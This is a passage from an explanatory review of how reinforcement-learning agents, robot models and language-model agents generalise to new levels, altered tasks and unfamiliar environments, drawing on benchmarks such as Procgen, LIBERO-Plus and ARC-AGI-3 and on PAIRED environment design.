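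Agents trained on a new generated level in every episode had no fixed level to memorise. They averaged 3.56 out of 6.87 on fresh levels from the same generator, but did worse on every human-designed level. The gap was wider in *Frogs*, a version of *Frogger*, where one group of agents won 57% of the hardest generated levels and none of the human-designed ones. In *Solarfox*, agents did about as well on most human-designed levels as on generated ones. An agent can therefore overfit to a generator as well as to a level, and how much this matters depends on the levels the generator produces.

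### Atari's built-in variations

Many Atari cartridges came with alternative modes and difficulty settings, which their designers made to entertain people rather than to make agents fail. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used these variations to test how well DQN generalises. They trained DQN on the default version of each game for 50 million frames and tested it on the variations. For comparison, they trained other DQN agents from scratch on each variation for the same number of frames.

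| Variation | Trained on default game | Trained on the variation |
|---|---|---|
| *Freeway*: cars change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| *Freeway*: more and faster vehicles | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| *Hero*: game starts at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 |
| *Breakout*: bricks invisible until hit | 43 | 68 |
| *Space Invaders*: shields move from side to side | 259 | 754 |
| *Space Invaders*: aliens invisible until hit | 179 | 518 |

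The comparison agents help to show whether a low score reflects poor generalisation or a harder game. With moving shields, they scored 754, slightly more than the 687 that DQN scored on the default game in Machado and colleagues' experiments, so the variation is no harder to learn. Yet the agents trained on the default game scored only about a third as much. The result for faster *Freeway* traffic is less informative, because even the agents trained on it mostly failed.

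### Separate levels from one generator

The Atari games that have such variations average fewer than ten each, too few for large training and test sets. A level generator removes this limit, because the experimenter can train agents on some seeds and test them on others. CoinRun has about 4.3 billion (2³²) seeds, so the two sets are unlikely to overlap.

Cobbe and colleagues used CoinRun to measure how many training levels an agent needs to generalise to new ones. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and another agent on an unlimited supply, for 256 million steps each. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, and the gap between training and test performance was still noticeable at 16,000. The agent with unlimited levels, which encountered about 2 million of them, did best on the test levels.

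With 500 training levels, random actions during training improved test scores more than any standard regularisation technique did. Noise had helped less in the maze study, and Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit to vary between environments.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues extended the method to the 16 games of Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap.

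They also tried a training setup closer to ordinary Atari. Every episode began on the same first level, and completing a level led to the next one in a fixed order. The agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Tests with the levels in a random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general. An agent can therefore play many different levels in an episode and still be training in a single static environment.

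#### Why training scores can rise with more levels

In many Procgen games, training scores rose as the number of levels grew past a certain point, whereas in supervised learning a model usually fits a larger training set less well. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum, which is consistent with the rising scores but not proven by them. The generator produces both easy and hard levels, and an untrained agent can earn some reward on the easy ones. If it learns skills there that also work on harder levels, instead of memorising each level separately, it can make progress on levels that would have been too difficult to learn from alone.

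#### What the level counts mean now

The figures of 4,000 and 10,000 levels are past results for particular agents, and other agents may need a different number. In CoinRun, a deeper network generalised better than a shallow one at every size of training set. Later methods such as ExpGen did much better than PPO on new levels of some Procgen games after training on only 200 levels.

### Changing physical parameters

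Two seeds give two different levels, but the seeds do not show how the levels differ. *CARL* (2021) introduced a library of environments that vary through named numbers, called contexts. According to *Contextualize Me* (2022), these numbers include gravity, friction, joint stiffness, torso mass and the strength of a robot's motors. An experimenter can change one and hold the others fixed, but has to choose sensible values. If gravity is negative, a simulated body may fly upwards and never reach its goal.

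Numerical contexts allow tests to separate interpolation from extrapolation. If an agent trains with gravity between 8 and 12 m/s², testing it at 10.3, a value it hasn't seen, is interpolation, and testing it at 15 is extrapolation. In *CARL*'s experiments, agents generalised well to new contexts from the training distribution but failed outside it. Wider variation also made learning harder, and it could help to tell the agent the context.

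The distinction becomes less clear when a context has more than one dimension. In *Fast Adaptation to New Environments via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions*, Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) trained simulated four-legged robots in wind from 15 directions, 18 degrees apart, and tested them in the five directions that completed the circle. The test directions were up to 54 degrees from the nearest training direction. The north–south and east–west components of the test winds had each taken similar values in training, but never in the same combinations.

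A single PPO policy trained on all the training directions generalised poorly. The researchers' method did better by first acting for at most four steps to infer how the environment behaves, then choosing the policy it predicts will earn the most reward there. In two similar tasks, a swimming robot in a current and a spaceship near electric charges, it sometimes did nearly as well as agents trained directly on the test environments.

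#### Average and worst cases

Good average performance within the training range can hide bad failures. Budhraja, Gangrade and colleagues (2026), in *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL*, used CARL to train agents on 300 contexts and measured their worst result over a set of evaluation contexts:

robustness gap = max_c [J\*(c) − J(c)] / |J\*(c)|

J(c) is the agent's average return in context c, and J\*(c) is the average return of a policy that knows the true parameters. The agent has to estimate those parameters from the results of its actions, so the gap between J\*(c) and J(c) measures how much return it loses by not knowing the context. When only friction varied in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the agent lost 3% to 4% in the worst case, whichever kind of network it used. In a lunar-landing game with varying sideways gravity, an agent whose network kept a running memory of the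 episode lost 21%, while one whose network received only the last four steps lost 147%. Losses can exceed 100% because returns can be negative.

#### Heating 6,000 buildings

*Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to heating, ventilation and air conditioning. It has 6,000 simulated buildings, 1,000 each of six types, from houses to medium-sized offices. Buildings of the same type differ in features such as size, insulation and local climate. The reward penalises deviations from rooms' target temperatures and, in some tasks, also penalises energy use.

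In one experiment, the researchers trained a separate specialist agent for each of 100 test houses. They also trained general agents, which moved to a new training house after every episode. Some of these general agents received a description of each house, including its floor area and year of construction. The specialists controlled the temperature best. The general agents with a description did better than those without, but both kinds failed badly in a few houses.

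The researchers tested each specialist in the house it had trained in, so the specialists' results are training scores and show what is possible rather than how well an agent generalises. The general agents also saw little variety. Every agent trained for 4 million steps and each episode lasted 25,920 steps, so a general agent had time for only about 154 episodes, far fewer than the roughly 900 training houses. More training might narrow the difference.

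### Robots and the LIBERO tests

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs movements of a robot's arm. LIBERO is a standard simulated benchmark for these models, and it provides 50 human demonstrations of each task for them to imitate. Many models succeed on LIBERO more than 90% of the time, but *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to notice.

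LIBERO-PRO changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings, one at a time. The success rates of two leading models, OpenVLA and π0, fell to nearly zero when the objects' positions changed. A newer model, π0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time in one of the four groups of tasks.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 10,030 altered tasks covering seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates from the researchers' initial study, in which they made one change at a time. OpenVLA-OFT is an improved version of OpenVLA that also uses a camera on the robot's wrist, and the researchers tested a variant without that camera.

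| Model | Original | Scene camera moved | Robot starts in new pose | Instruction reworded | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
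| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |

Moving the camera or changing the robot's starting pose reduced most models' performance the most. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) suggests this is because many models express movements in fixed world coordinates, so the same intended grasp can require quite different numbers when the viewpoint or starting pose changes.

The wrist camera explains some of the apparent robustness. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the scene camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time. Moving the scene camera does not affect the wrist view, so *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) treats the wrist view as a possible shortcut and hides it in both training and testing.

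In tests of OpenVLA-OFT, Fei and colleagues found that pairs of changes consistently did more harm than they would if the effects of each change were independent. For example, if one change leaves 80% of the original successes and another leaves 50%, independent effects would leave 40% when both changes are made.

#### Do the robots replay memorised motions?

Zhou and colleagues interpret the failures as memorisation of action sequences and layouts. In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it grasped at the empty space. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

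Fei and colleagues found similar behaviour in OpenVLA-OFT, which did almost as well without any instruction in the Object group of tasks. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell nearly to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original one. A model can therefore score well on reworded instructions by ignoring them.

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) labelled 381 attempts by π0.5 at altered tasks. In 69%, the robot carried out a familiar behaviour from training, either for the original task or for another one. In 27%, it did what the altered task required or came close. Its movements became incoherent in only 4%.

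The robot was also using its cameras. When the researchers moved the target object 10 cm, π0.5 followed it. When they swapped two objects, it often went for the object now in the target's usual place. In all nine tests where they swapped the objects and then shifted them, the robot tracked the wrong object to its shifted position. It chose the wrong familiar task and then used vision to carry it out, whereas the Brute on Atari replayed a fixed list of movements.

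The training data allowed this because each instruction came with a narrow range of similar movements. A model could fit the demonstrations by linking each instruction to its movements, without learning how they should change with the scene. In most LIBERO tasks the scene also identifies the task, which may be why OpenVLA-OFT could manage without instructions in the Object group. Fei and colleagues found a large loss only in the group of long tasks, which is harder to explain because the ten tasks in the Goal group all share one scene.

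More demonstrations of the same kind did not solve the problem. Even with all the original data, the success rate after a position swap or a change of task stayed at least 34 percentage points below the rate on the original tasks. Chen and colleagues instead trained on each original scene together with a mirrored version, in which the same instruction called for a different movement. This raised π0.5's success after position swaps from 36% to 59%. On a real robot arm, a similar method raised success with objects in new positions from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40.

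The new scenes had to look different from the originals as well as require different movements. One early version mirrored the scenes from front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%, apparently because the model could no longer distinguish scenes that required different movements.

#### Scores in 2026

On LIBERO-Plus, recent models have recovered much of the loss. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 87.8% for a model trained only on the original demonstrations, about 2 points above π0.5. The model succeeded in 96.2% of tasks with a new starting pose, but in only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a changed layout. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another model scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without further training.

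Training on varied scenes helps too, but more with some changes than others. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful episodes that included similar kinds of change. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with moved cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. *Leap-VLA* (2026) marks this model's overall score as not comparable with those of models not trained on LIBERO-Plus data.

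LIBERO-PRO remains harder because moving an object or changing the task usually makes the demonstrated movement wrong. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) gives these success rates for its own model and two others:

| Model | Reworded instruction | Object appearance | Object position | Task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HABILIS | 93.0% | 71.9% | 18.1% | 21.5% | 51.1% |
| VLA-Adapter | 90.8% | 73.8% | 0.0% | 19.8% | 46.1% |
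| X-VLA | 82.9% | 78.4% | 1.6% | 16.4% | 44.8% |

Other developers have made more progress on the difficult changes. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports 45% averaged over position and task changes, compared with 11% for π0.5. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, report 55% for their start-up's model. They rearranged the human demonstrations into more than 130,000 training episodes with objects in new places, and gave the model a list of objects and their positions. When they shuffled the positions on that list but left the camera images unchanged, success in the Object group fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the model was relying on the list to decide where to move. The model did worst on long tasks with altered object appearance, perhaps because its training data did not vary textures or colours.

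Scores for the same model differ between papers, so comparisons need care. π0.5's average success after position changes is about 21% in results quoted in *Video Prediction Policy 2*, 25.7% in *PREM* (2026) and 36% in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Its score on changed tasks varies even more. Singh and Kanjilal note that it averages 1% on the public leaderboard but 26% in an independent test, and that the result depends on which instruction the experimenter gives the model. A robot that receives the old instruction will fail the new task however well it follows language, so some of the near-zero task scores may be weak evidence of memorisation.

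*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the benchmark, also alters the robot's sense of its own position and how it carries out its movements. Seven models that did well on the original tasks did much worse under these changes. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), another newer version, disrupts what the robot sees while it is working, in about 196,000 simulated episodes and 200 on a real arm. Models often succeeded even when much of an object was hidden, but did far worse when objects were not in their familiar places.

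## Transfer to an entirely different environment

The robots in the LIBERO tests kept the same arm and cameras when the scene changed, but an agent that moves from a web shop to a household game gets new observations, actions and rules all at once. A network that learned one Atari game from scratch can't make this move. It has one output for each joystick action and none for "open the fridge", and all its training comes from that game.

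A language model reads and writes text, so researchers can put it in any environment that they can describe in words. It also brings knowledge from pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text. Before any training in either environment, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B scored 67 out of 100 in BabyAI, a grid world, and 29 in WebShop. Training in one environment can therefore lower a model's score in another as well as raise it. Transfer from environment i to environment j is

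transfer(i → j) = score in j after training in i − score in j before that training

Xi and colleagues cite earlier work on both sides of whether reinforcement fine-tuning helps an agent transfer to a new environment. Some argue that it should disturb existing knowledge less than imitation does, because it rewards the outcome of a whole episode instead of making the model copy particular words. It may also teach habits that are useful almost anywhere, such as breaking a task into steps and changing course when an action fails. Others argue that the reward comes from one environment, so training favours whatever works there. This can narrow the range of things a model tries and damage its other skills. The agent also faces unfamiliar command names in a new environment, and some agents trained by imitation failed when only the names were changed.

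Most of that earlier work used tasks with a single answer. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) adds that much of the evidence for generalisation comes from new tasks of a familiar kind, such as shopping on a different website.

### Training in one of five environments

Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time and tested them in all five environments. WebShop and ALFWorld are the shop and the household game from earlier tests. In SearchQA the agent answers questions using a search engine, in TextCraft it makes items from *Minecraft* recipes, and in BabyAI it finds and moves objects. Each cell gives the 3B model's score, then the 7B model's.

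| Training | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 / 28.6 | 23.7 / 31.2 | 14.5 / 33.6 | 13.2 / 26.6 | 61.8 / 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | 87.9 / 86.5 | 25.8 / 33.3 | 18.5 / 40.8 | 23.1 / 24.1 | 70.9 / 79.2 | +6.3 / +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 23.0 / 47.1 | 41.8 / 46.1 | 22.8 / 35.3 | 12.1 / 16.8 | 65.7 / 80.3 | +4.7 / +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 14.5 / 38.3 | 22.2 / 32.2 | 73.9 / 80.9 | 11.0 / 31.5 | 63.7 / 78.0 | −0.7 / +6.7 |
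| ALFWorld | 21.9 / 34.3 | 23.5 / 29.6 | 24.9 / 36.1 | 91.8 / 92.0 | 64.7 / 72.9 | +4.9 / +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 28.4 / 10.3 | 22.6 / 29.4 | 16.8 / 39.3 | 4.5 / 28.1 | 86.6 / 88.8 | +1.4 / −3.2 |

Training the 3B model on ALFWorld raised its score by 78.6 points there and by an average of 4.9 points in the other environments. Across all five training environments, the 3B model gained an average of 51 points in the environment it was trained on but only 3.3 in the others. The 7B model gained 41 and 3.4 points. Transfer was usually positive but small, with scores rising in 28 of the 40 tests in new environments.

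The largest gain in a new environment came from training on a related task, SearchQA, which raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. In one recorded episode, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and got irrelevant products, while the trained model searched for the key details. Training on WebShop added only about 2 points on SearchQA.

ALFWorld and SearchQA were the hardest environments to transfer to. Xi and colleagues attribute this to strict rules about valid actions and a lack of useful feedback. ALFWorld, for example, responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens." In SearchQA, an agent trained on ALFWorld kept repeating nearly the same search and the same wrong answer, while one trained on SearchQA made its searches more specific until it recovered.

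BabyAI training cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to depend on the list of available actions BabyAI provides at every step, which would make the list a shortcut. But the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, which this explanation does not account for. The 3B model's score fell in ALFWorld instead. Repeated training runs would help show whether the difference is due to model size or chance.

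The researchers also used another language model, GPT-5-mini, to classify the agents' failures. In WebShop, contradictions and forgotten steps accounted for 4.3% of failures among agents trained there and 21.9% among agents trained elsewhere. In every environment, more than a tenth of failures came from agents that settled on an answer without checking it.

### Harder tasks in the same environment

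Transfer was much stronger when only the difficulty changed. Xi and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7B model succeeded. The table gives that model's scores on the hard tasks.

| Environment | Before training | After training on easy tasks | After training on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
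| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy tasks raised scores on hard ones by an average of 40 points, nearly as much as the 45 points from training on the hard tasks. The commands, feedback and rules stay the same when a task gets harder, so the agent can reuse what it learned about them. Good scores on harder tasks in the training environment are therefore weak evidence that an agent will do well in a different one.

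Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones. This order gave the best overall score in five of the ten combinations of environment and model size.

### Training in several environments

An agent trained in one environment after another might forget the earlier ones. Xi and colleagues tested this with the 7B model on all 20 ordered pairs of environments. On average, training in a second environment lowered the score in the first by only 2 points. The largest loss was 9 points, on TextCraft after training on SearchQA.

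Xi and colleagues write that the model's score in the second environment matches or exceeds that of a model trained only there. Their detailed results are slightly less favourable. The score was lower in 15 of the 20 pairs, and the average across all 20 was 2.3 points lower.

Training in a second environment barely improved transfer to the remaining three. Averaged over the 20 pairs, scores in those three were 3.8 points above the untrained model's, compared with 3.4 after training in one environment. The choice and order of environments mattered more. Training on ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised the WebShop score to 53.0, higher than after training on either alone. Training on ALFWorld and then WebShop reduced the BabyAI score from 67.0 to 49.7.

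The researchers also trained a model on a random mixture of tasks from all five environments. It performed about as well as models trained on the five in sequence, although the researchers tested only a few of the possible sequences. Either method can produce one agent that handles all five environments. Neither result measures transfer, because no unfamiliar environment was left for testing.

### What makes a training environment transfer

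Liu and colleagues studied which properties of a training environment best protect a model's performance in other environments. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. Their model, Llama-3.1-8B, almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so reinforcement learning had almost no successes to reward. They therefore prepared two starting models. One was briefly trained with reinforcement learning in WebShop. The other learned to imitate expert episodes from SciWorld and the model's own episodes from ALFWorld and WebShop.

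They then trained each starting model in one environment and tested it in the others. Success rates fell in 16 of 18 cases, whereas Xi and colleagues mostly found small gains. Part of the decline may be forgetting, because both starting models had already trained in some of the test environments. The first model's WebShop success rate fell from 34.4% to about 15% after training in either ALFWorld or Sokoban. Xi and colleagues found much less forgetting, but they used a different family of models and trained them fully in the first environment before moving to the next. The two studies do not show which of these differences matters.

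Two properties correlated with how well performance held up. Liu and colleagues measured the richness of state information by the average number of characters in an observation, and planning complexity by the average number of steps in an episode, counting each failed episode as the maximum of 50 steps. The last column gives the success rate after training as a share of the rate before, averaged over the other three environments. All the figures come from the second starting model.

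| Training environment | Characters per observation | Steps per episode | Success kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 90% |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 84% |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 73% |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 68% |

The realism of the training environment did not predict transfer. The model succeeded in 13% of SciWorld's laboratory tasks after training on Sokoban's abstract puzzles and in 10% after training on ALFWorld's household tasks, even though the household tasks resemble SciWorld's more closely.

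Liu and colleagues trained the model longer in SciWorld and Sokoban to test another possible explanation, that it changed less there because it learned less. Sokoban success then rose by 68 points, more than the 61-point gain from ALFWorld training, and the model still kept 77% of its success elsewhere.

Four environments are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". ALFWorld's episodes were only 1.5 steps shorter than SciWorld's, so planning complexity barely differs between the best and worst training environments. The measure also depends on how often the chosen model fails.

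#### Irrelevant details in observations

Richness is easier to change than planning complexity, so Liu and colleagues tested it directly with a form of state randomisation. In about half of the training episodes, they added text irrelevant to the goal. An agent slicing an apple in ALFWorld might read that the wall is painted blue, or that a monitor is showing a shopping page. The tasks, actions and rewards stayed the same.

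The experiments covered training in ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban with both starting models, giving 15 results in other environments. The average success rate there was 23.2% before reinforcement training, 16.4% after ordinary training and 19.2% after training with irrelevant details. Adding the details therefore prevented about two fifths of the loss. It raised success in 11 of the 15 cases, lowered it in three and left it unchanged in one, while performance in the training environment fell only slightly. However, too much extra text made the tasks too hard to learn.

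Liu and colleagues take this as proof that richness causes better transfer. But the added text also varied, so variety may have helped more than length, just as varied backgrounds helped the agents in *KAGE-Bench*. Adding the same long irrelevant passage to every observation would help separate the effects of length and variety.

#### Imitation and explicit reasoning

Imitating WebShop episodes before reinforcement training helped a model retain its WebShop skill but not its Sokoban skill. After reinforcement training on Sokoban, the model without this imitation step lost 56% of its WebShop success rate, while the model with it lost 11%. After reinforcement training on WebShop, the Sokoban success rate rose slightly for the model without the imitation step but fell by 36% for the model with it. Neither model had imitated Sokoban episodes.

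Liu and colleagues also trained and tested models that wrote actions without reasoning first. These models did worse in unfamiliar environments than models that reasoned in 13 of 17 comparisons. In the most extreme case, a model trained on ALFWorld succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks with reasoning and 1.0% without. In ALFWorld, one model did slightly better without reasoning, at 77% compared with 73%, so a developer who tested only there might have removed the reasoning.

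The researchers suggest that writing out reasoning makes a model less likely to rely on habits that work in only one environment. Their models either reasoned in both training and testing or in neither, so the benefit could also come from reasoning during the test. The paper's success rates are more reliable than its summary percentages, some of which show impossible drops in success of more than 200%.

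### Corecraft

*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger transfer from a single detailed environment. Corecraft simulates customer support at an online shop for computer parts. It has 23 tools and more than 2,500 linked records, including orders, products, warranties and support tickets. Some records are incomplete, and a search may return only the first ten results without indicating that there are more.

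The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 tasks. Experts had written a checklist for each task, and the reward was the share of items that another language model judged the agent had met. After one pass through the tasks, the agent took four tests outside Corecraft, two of them from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

| Test | Before | After | Gain in points |
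|---|---|---|---|
| Corecraft, 150 held-out tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% | 11.4 |
| τ²-Bench, retail customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 |
| Berkeley, several calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 |
| Berkeley, single calls | 91.5% | 93.5% | 2.0 |

The gains on τ²-Bench and Toolathlon were about 60% as large as the gain on Corecraft. In Xi and colleagues' study, the average gain in other environments was less than a tenth of the gain in the training environment. The τ²-Bench tasks are close to Corecraft's, since both involve customer service for a retailer. Toolathlon is stronger evidence of transfer because it includes work such as grading assignments and managing servers. The share of Toolathlon tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts rose from 9.3% to 17.6%.

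Mehta and colleagues all work at Surge AI, and Corecraft is the first environment in the company's own suite, so the company has an interest in showing that detailed environments make good training material. The gains match the reported scores, but they trained one model in one environment and had no simpler version for comparison. They credit the quality, diversity and realism of the tasks, and leave separating their effects to future work. Corecraft also has crowded observations and long tasks, the two properties that Liu and colleagues linked to better transfer, so realism may have contributed little. The difference from Xi and colleagues' results could also come from GLM 4.6's size or from the similarity of the tests.

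### Frontier models in unfamiliar games

The models in the two cross-environment studies had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the strongest current models are far more capable. ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games released in March 2026, tests how these stronger models handle unfamiliar rules. At each step, the agent receives a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but is not told the rules or the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

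The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people playing for the first time. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, keeps some games hidden so that developers cannot have their agents memorise them.

At first, frontier models almost completely failed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores below 0.5% for both models. Pretraining could even hurt performance, because models sometimes applied ideas from the wrong game in their training data, an ARC Prize finding relayed in a personal note, *gap between human frontier models*.

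Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September results, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports those from December. The two columns differ in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

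| Model | Results from 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote compact notes on object positions, the effects of actions and its plans. A smaller open model can also do well with suitable software. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests ideas about a game with short bursts of actions and saves confirmed rules in files. The agent scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without any training on the test games.

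Memory within the episode explains much of the difference between harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happened when the harness kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensed its history. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). The earlier harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' argument that an agent facing unknown rules needs memory to learn from its own actions.

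The benefit of extra reasoning also depended on memory. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including "none".

Language-model agents therefore do not all fail in unfamiliar environments. But these scores do not overturn the small-model results, because the scores reflect all of a model's training, whereas Xi and colleagues measured how much one training environment added. Their 7B model gained no more from transfer than their 3B model did, and Corecraft reported larger gains but included no matching test on a small model. Repeating the one-environment experiment with a frontier model would show whether training in one environment still adds little in others, or does harm.

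The hidden games also differ less from the public games than a household differs from a web shop. They use the same kind of grid, so a developer could train an agent on the public games or similar ones, and a hidden game would then be more like a new Procgen level than a new environment. ARC Prize also notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive but says the key unknown is how robustly it can model new environments.

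## Choosing the environments to train on

A designer with a simulator can choose which versions of it an agent trains on. The standard method is domain randomisation, which draws each episode's settings at random from ranges the designer chooses. A simulated robot might face different friction, lighting and objects in each episode.

Choosing an environment's settings at random can waste much of the training. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses a grid world in which an agent sees only nearby squares and has to find a goal among blocks. Blocks placed at random rarely line up into walls, so the agent gets little practice with anything like a maze, and sometimes the blocks seal off the goal altogether. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues,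 2026) adds a key and a locked door to such a grid. Most random levels have a route that avoids the door, so the agent can usually ignore the key.

Domain randomisation also covers only what its designer thought to vary. For example, CoinRun's generator always put the coin at the end of the level, so agents could learn to ignore the coin.

### Regret and PAIRED

A designer could instead train an adversary, a second program that builds levels where the agent scores badly. But the surest way to do that is to wall off the goal, and the agent learns nothing from an impossible level. Dennis and colleagues' adversary looks for high regret, which is the best achievable return in a level minus the agent's return:

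Regret(π, c) = max_π′ R(π′, c) − R(π, c)

The table gives invented returns for one agent in four levels, where a longer route earns less.

| Level | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in plain sight | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Goal behind a few walls | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Goal at the end of a long maze | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Goal sealed off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary trained to minimise the agent's return would seal off the goal, whereas one trained to maximise regret would put it behind a few walls. Failing such a level produces more regret than failing a long maze, because a quick solution gives a higher return. Maximising regret therefore tends to select the easiest levels that the agent still fails.

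Nobody usually knows the best achievable return in a new level. PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, estimates it with a second agent:

1. The adversary, a neural network, builds a level by placing the agent, then the goal, then the blocks one at a time.
2. The protagonist, which is the agent the designer wants to train, plays the level several times. So does the antagonist, a second agent.
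3. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the protagonist to lower this estimate, and the antagonist and adversary to raise it.

If the antagonist's best return is 0.9 and the protagonist averages 0.3, the adversary's reward is the difference, 0.6. If the goal is sealed off, both agents score 0, so the adversary's reward is also 0. The reward is 0 again on a level the protagonist has mastered, so the adversary has to build harder levels as the protagonist improves.

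Dennis and colleagues prove that if all three networks reach a suitable equilibrium, the protagonist's worst-case regret is as small as possible. The protagonist will then solve every solvable level, provided that some policy can do so and that success always yields a clearly higher reward than failure. However, training several networks against one another doesn't always reach such an equilibrium.

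The protagonist attempted mazes designed by people, 50 times each. It solved 40% of attempts at Labyrinth and 18% at a harder maze called Maze. Agents trained with domain randomisation solved neither, and those trained against a return-minimising adversary solved 10% of attempts at Labyrinth and none at Maze. PAIRED therefore taught some navigation that random blocks did not, although its agents still failed most attempts at both mazes.

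### Problems with estimating regret

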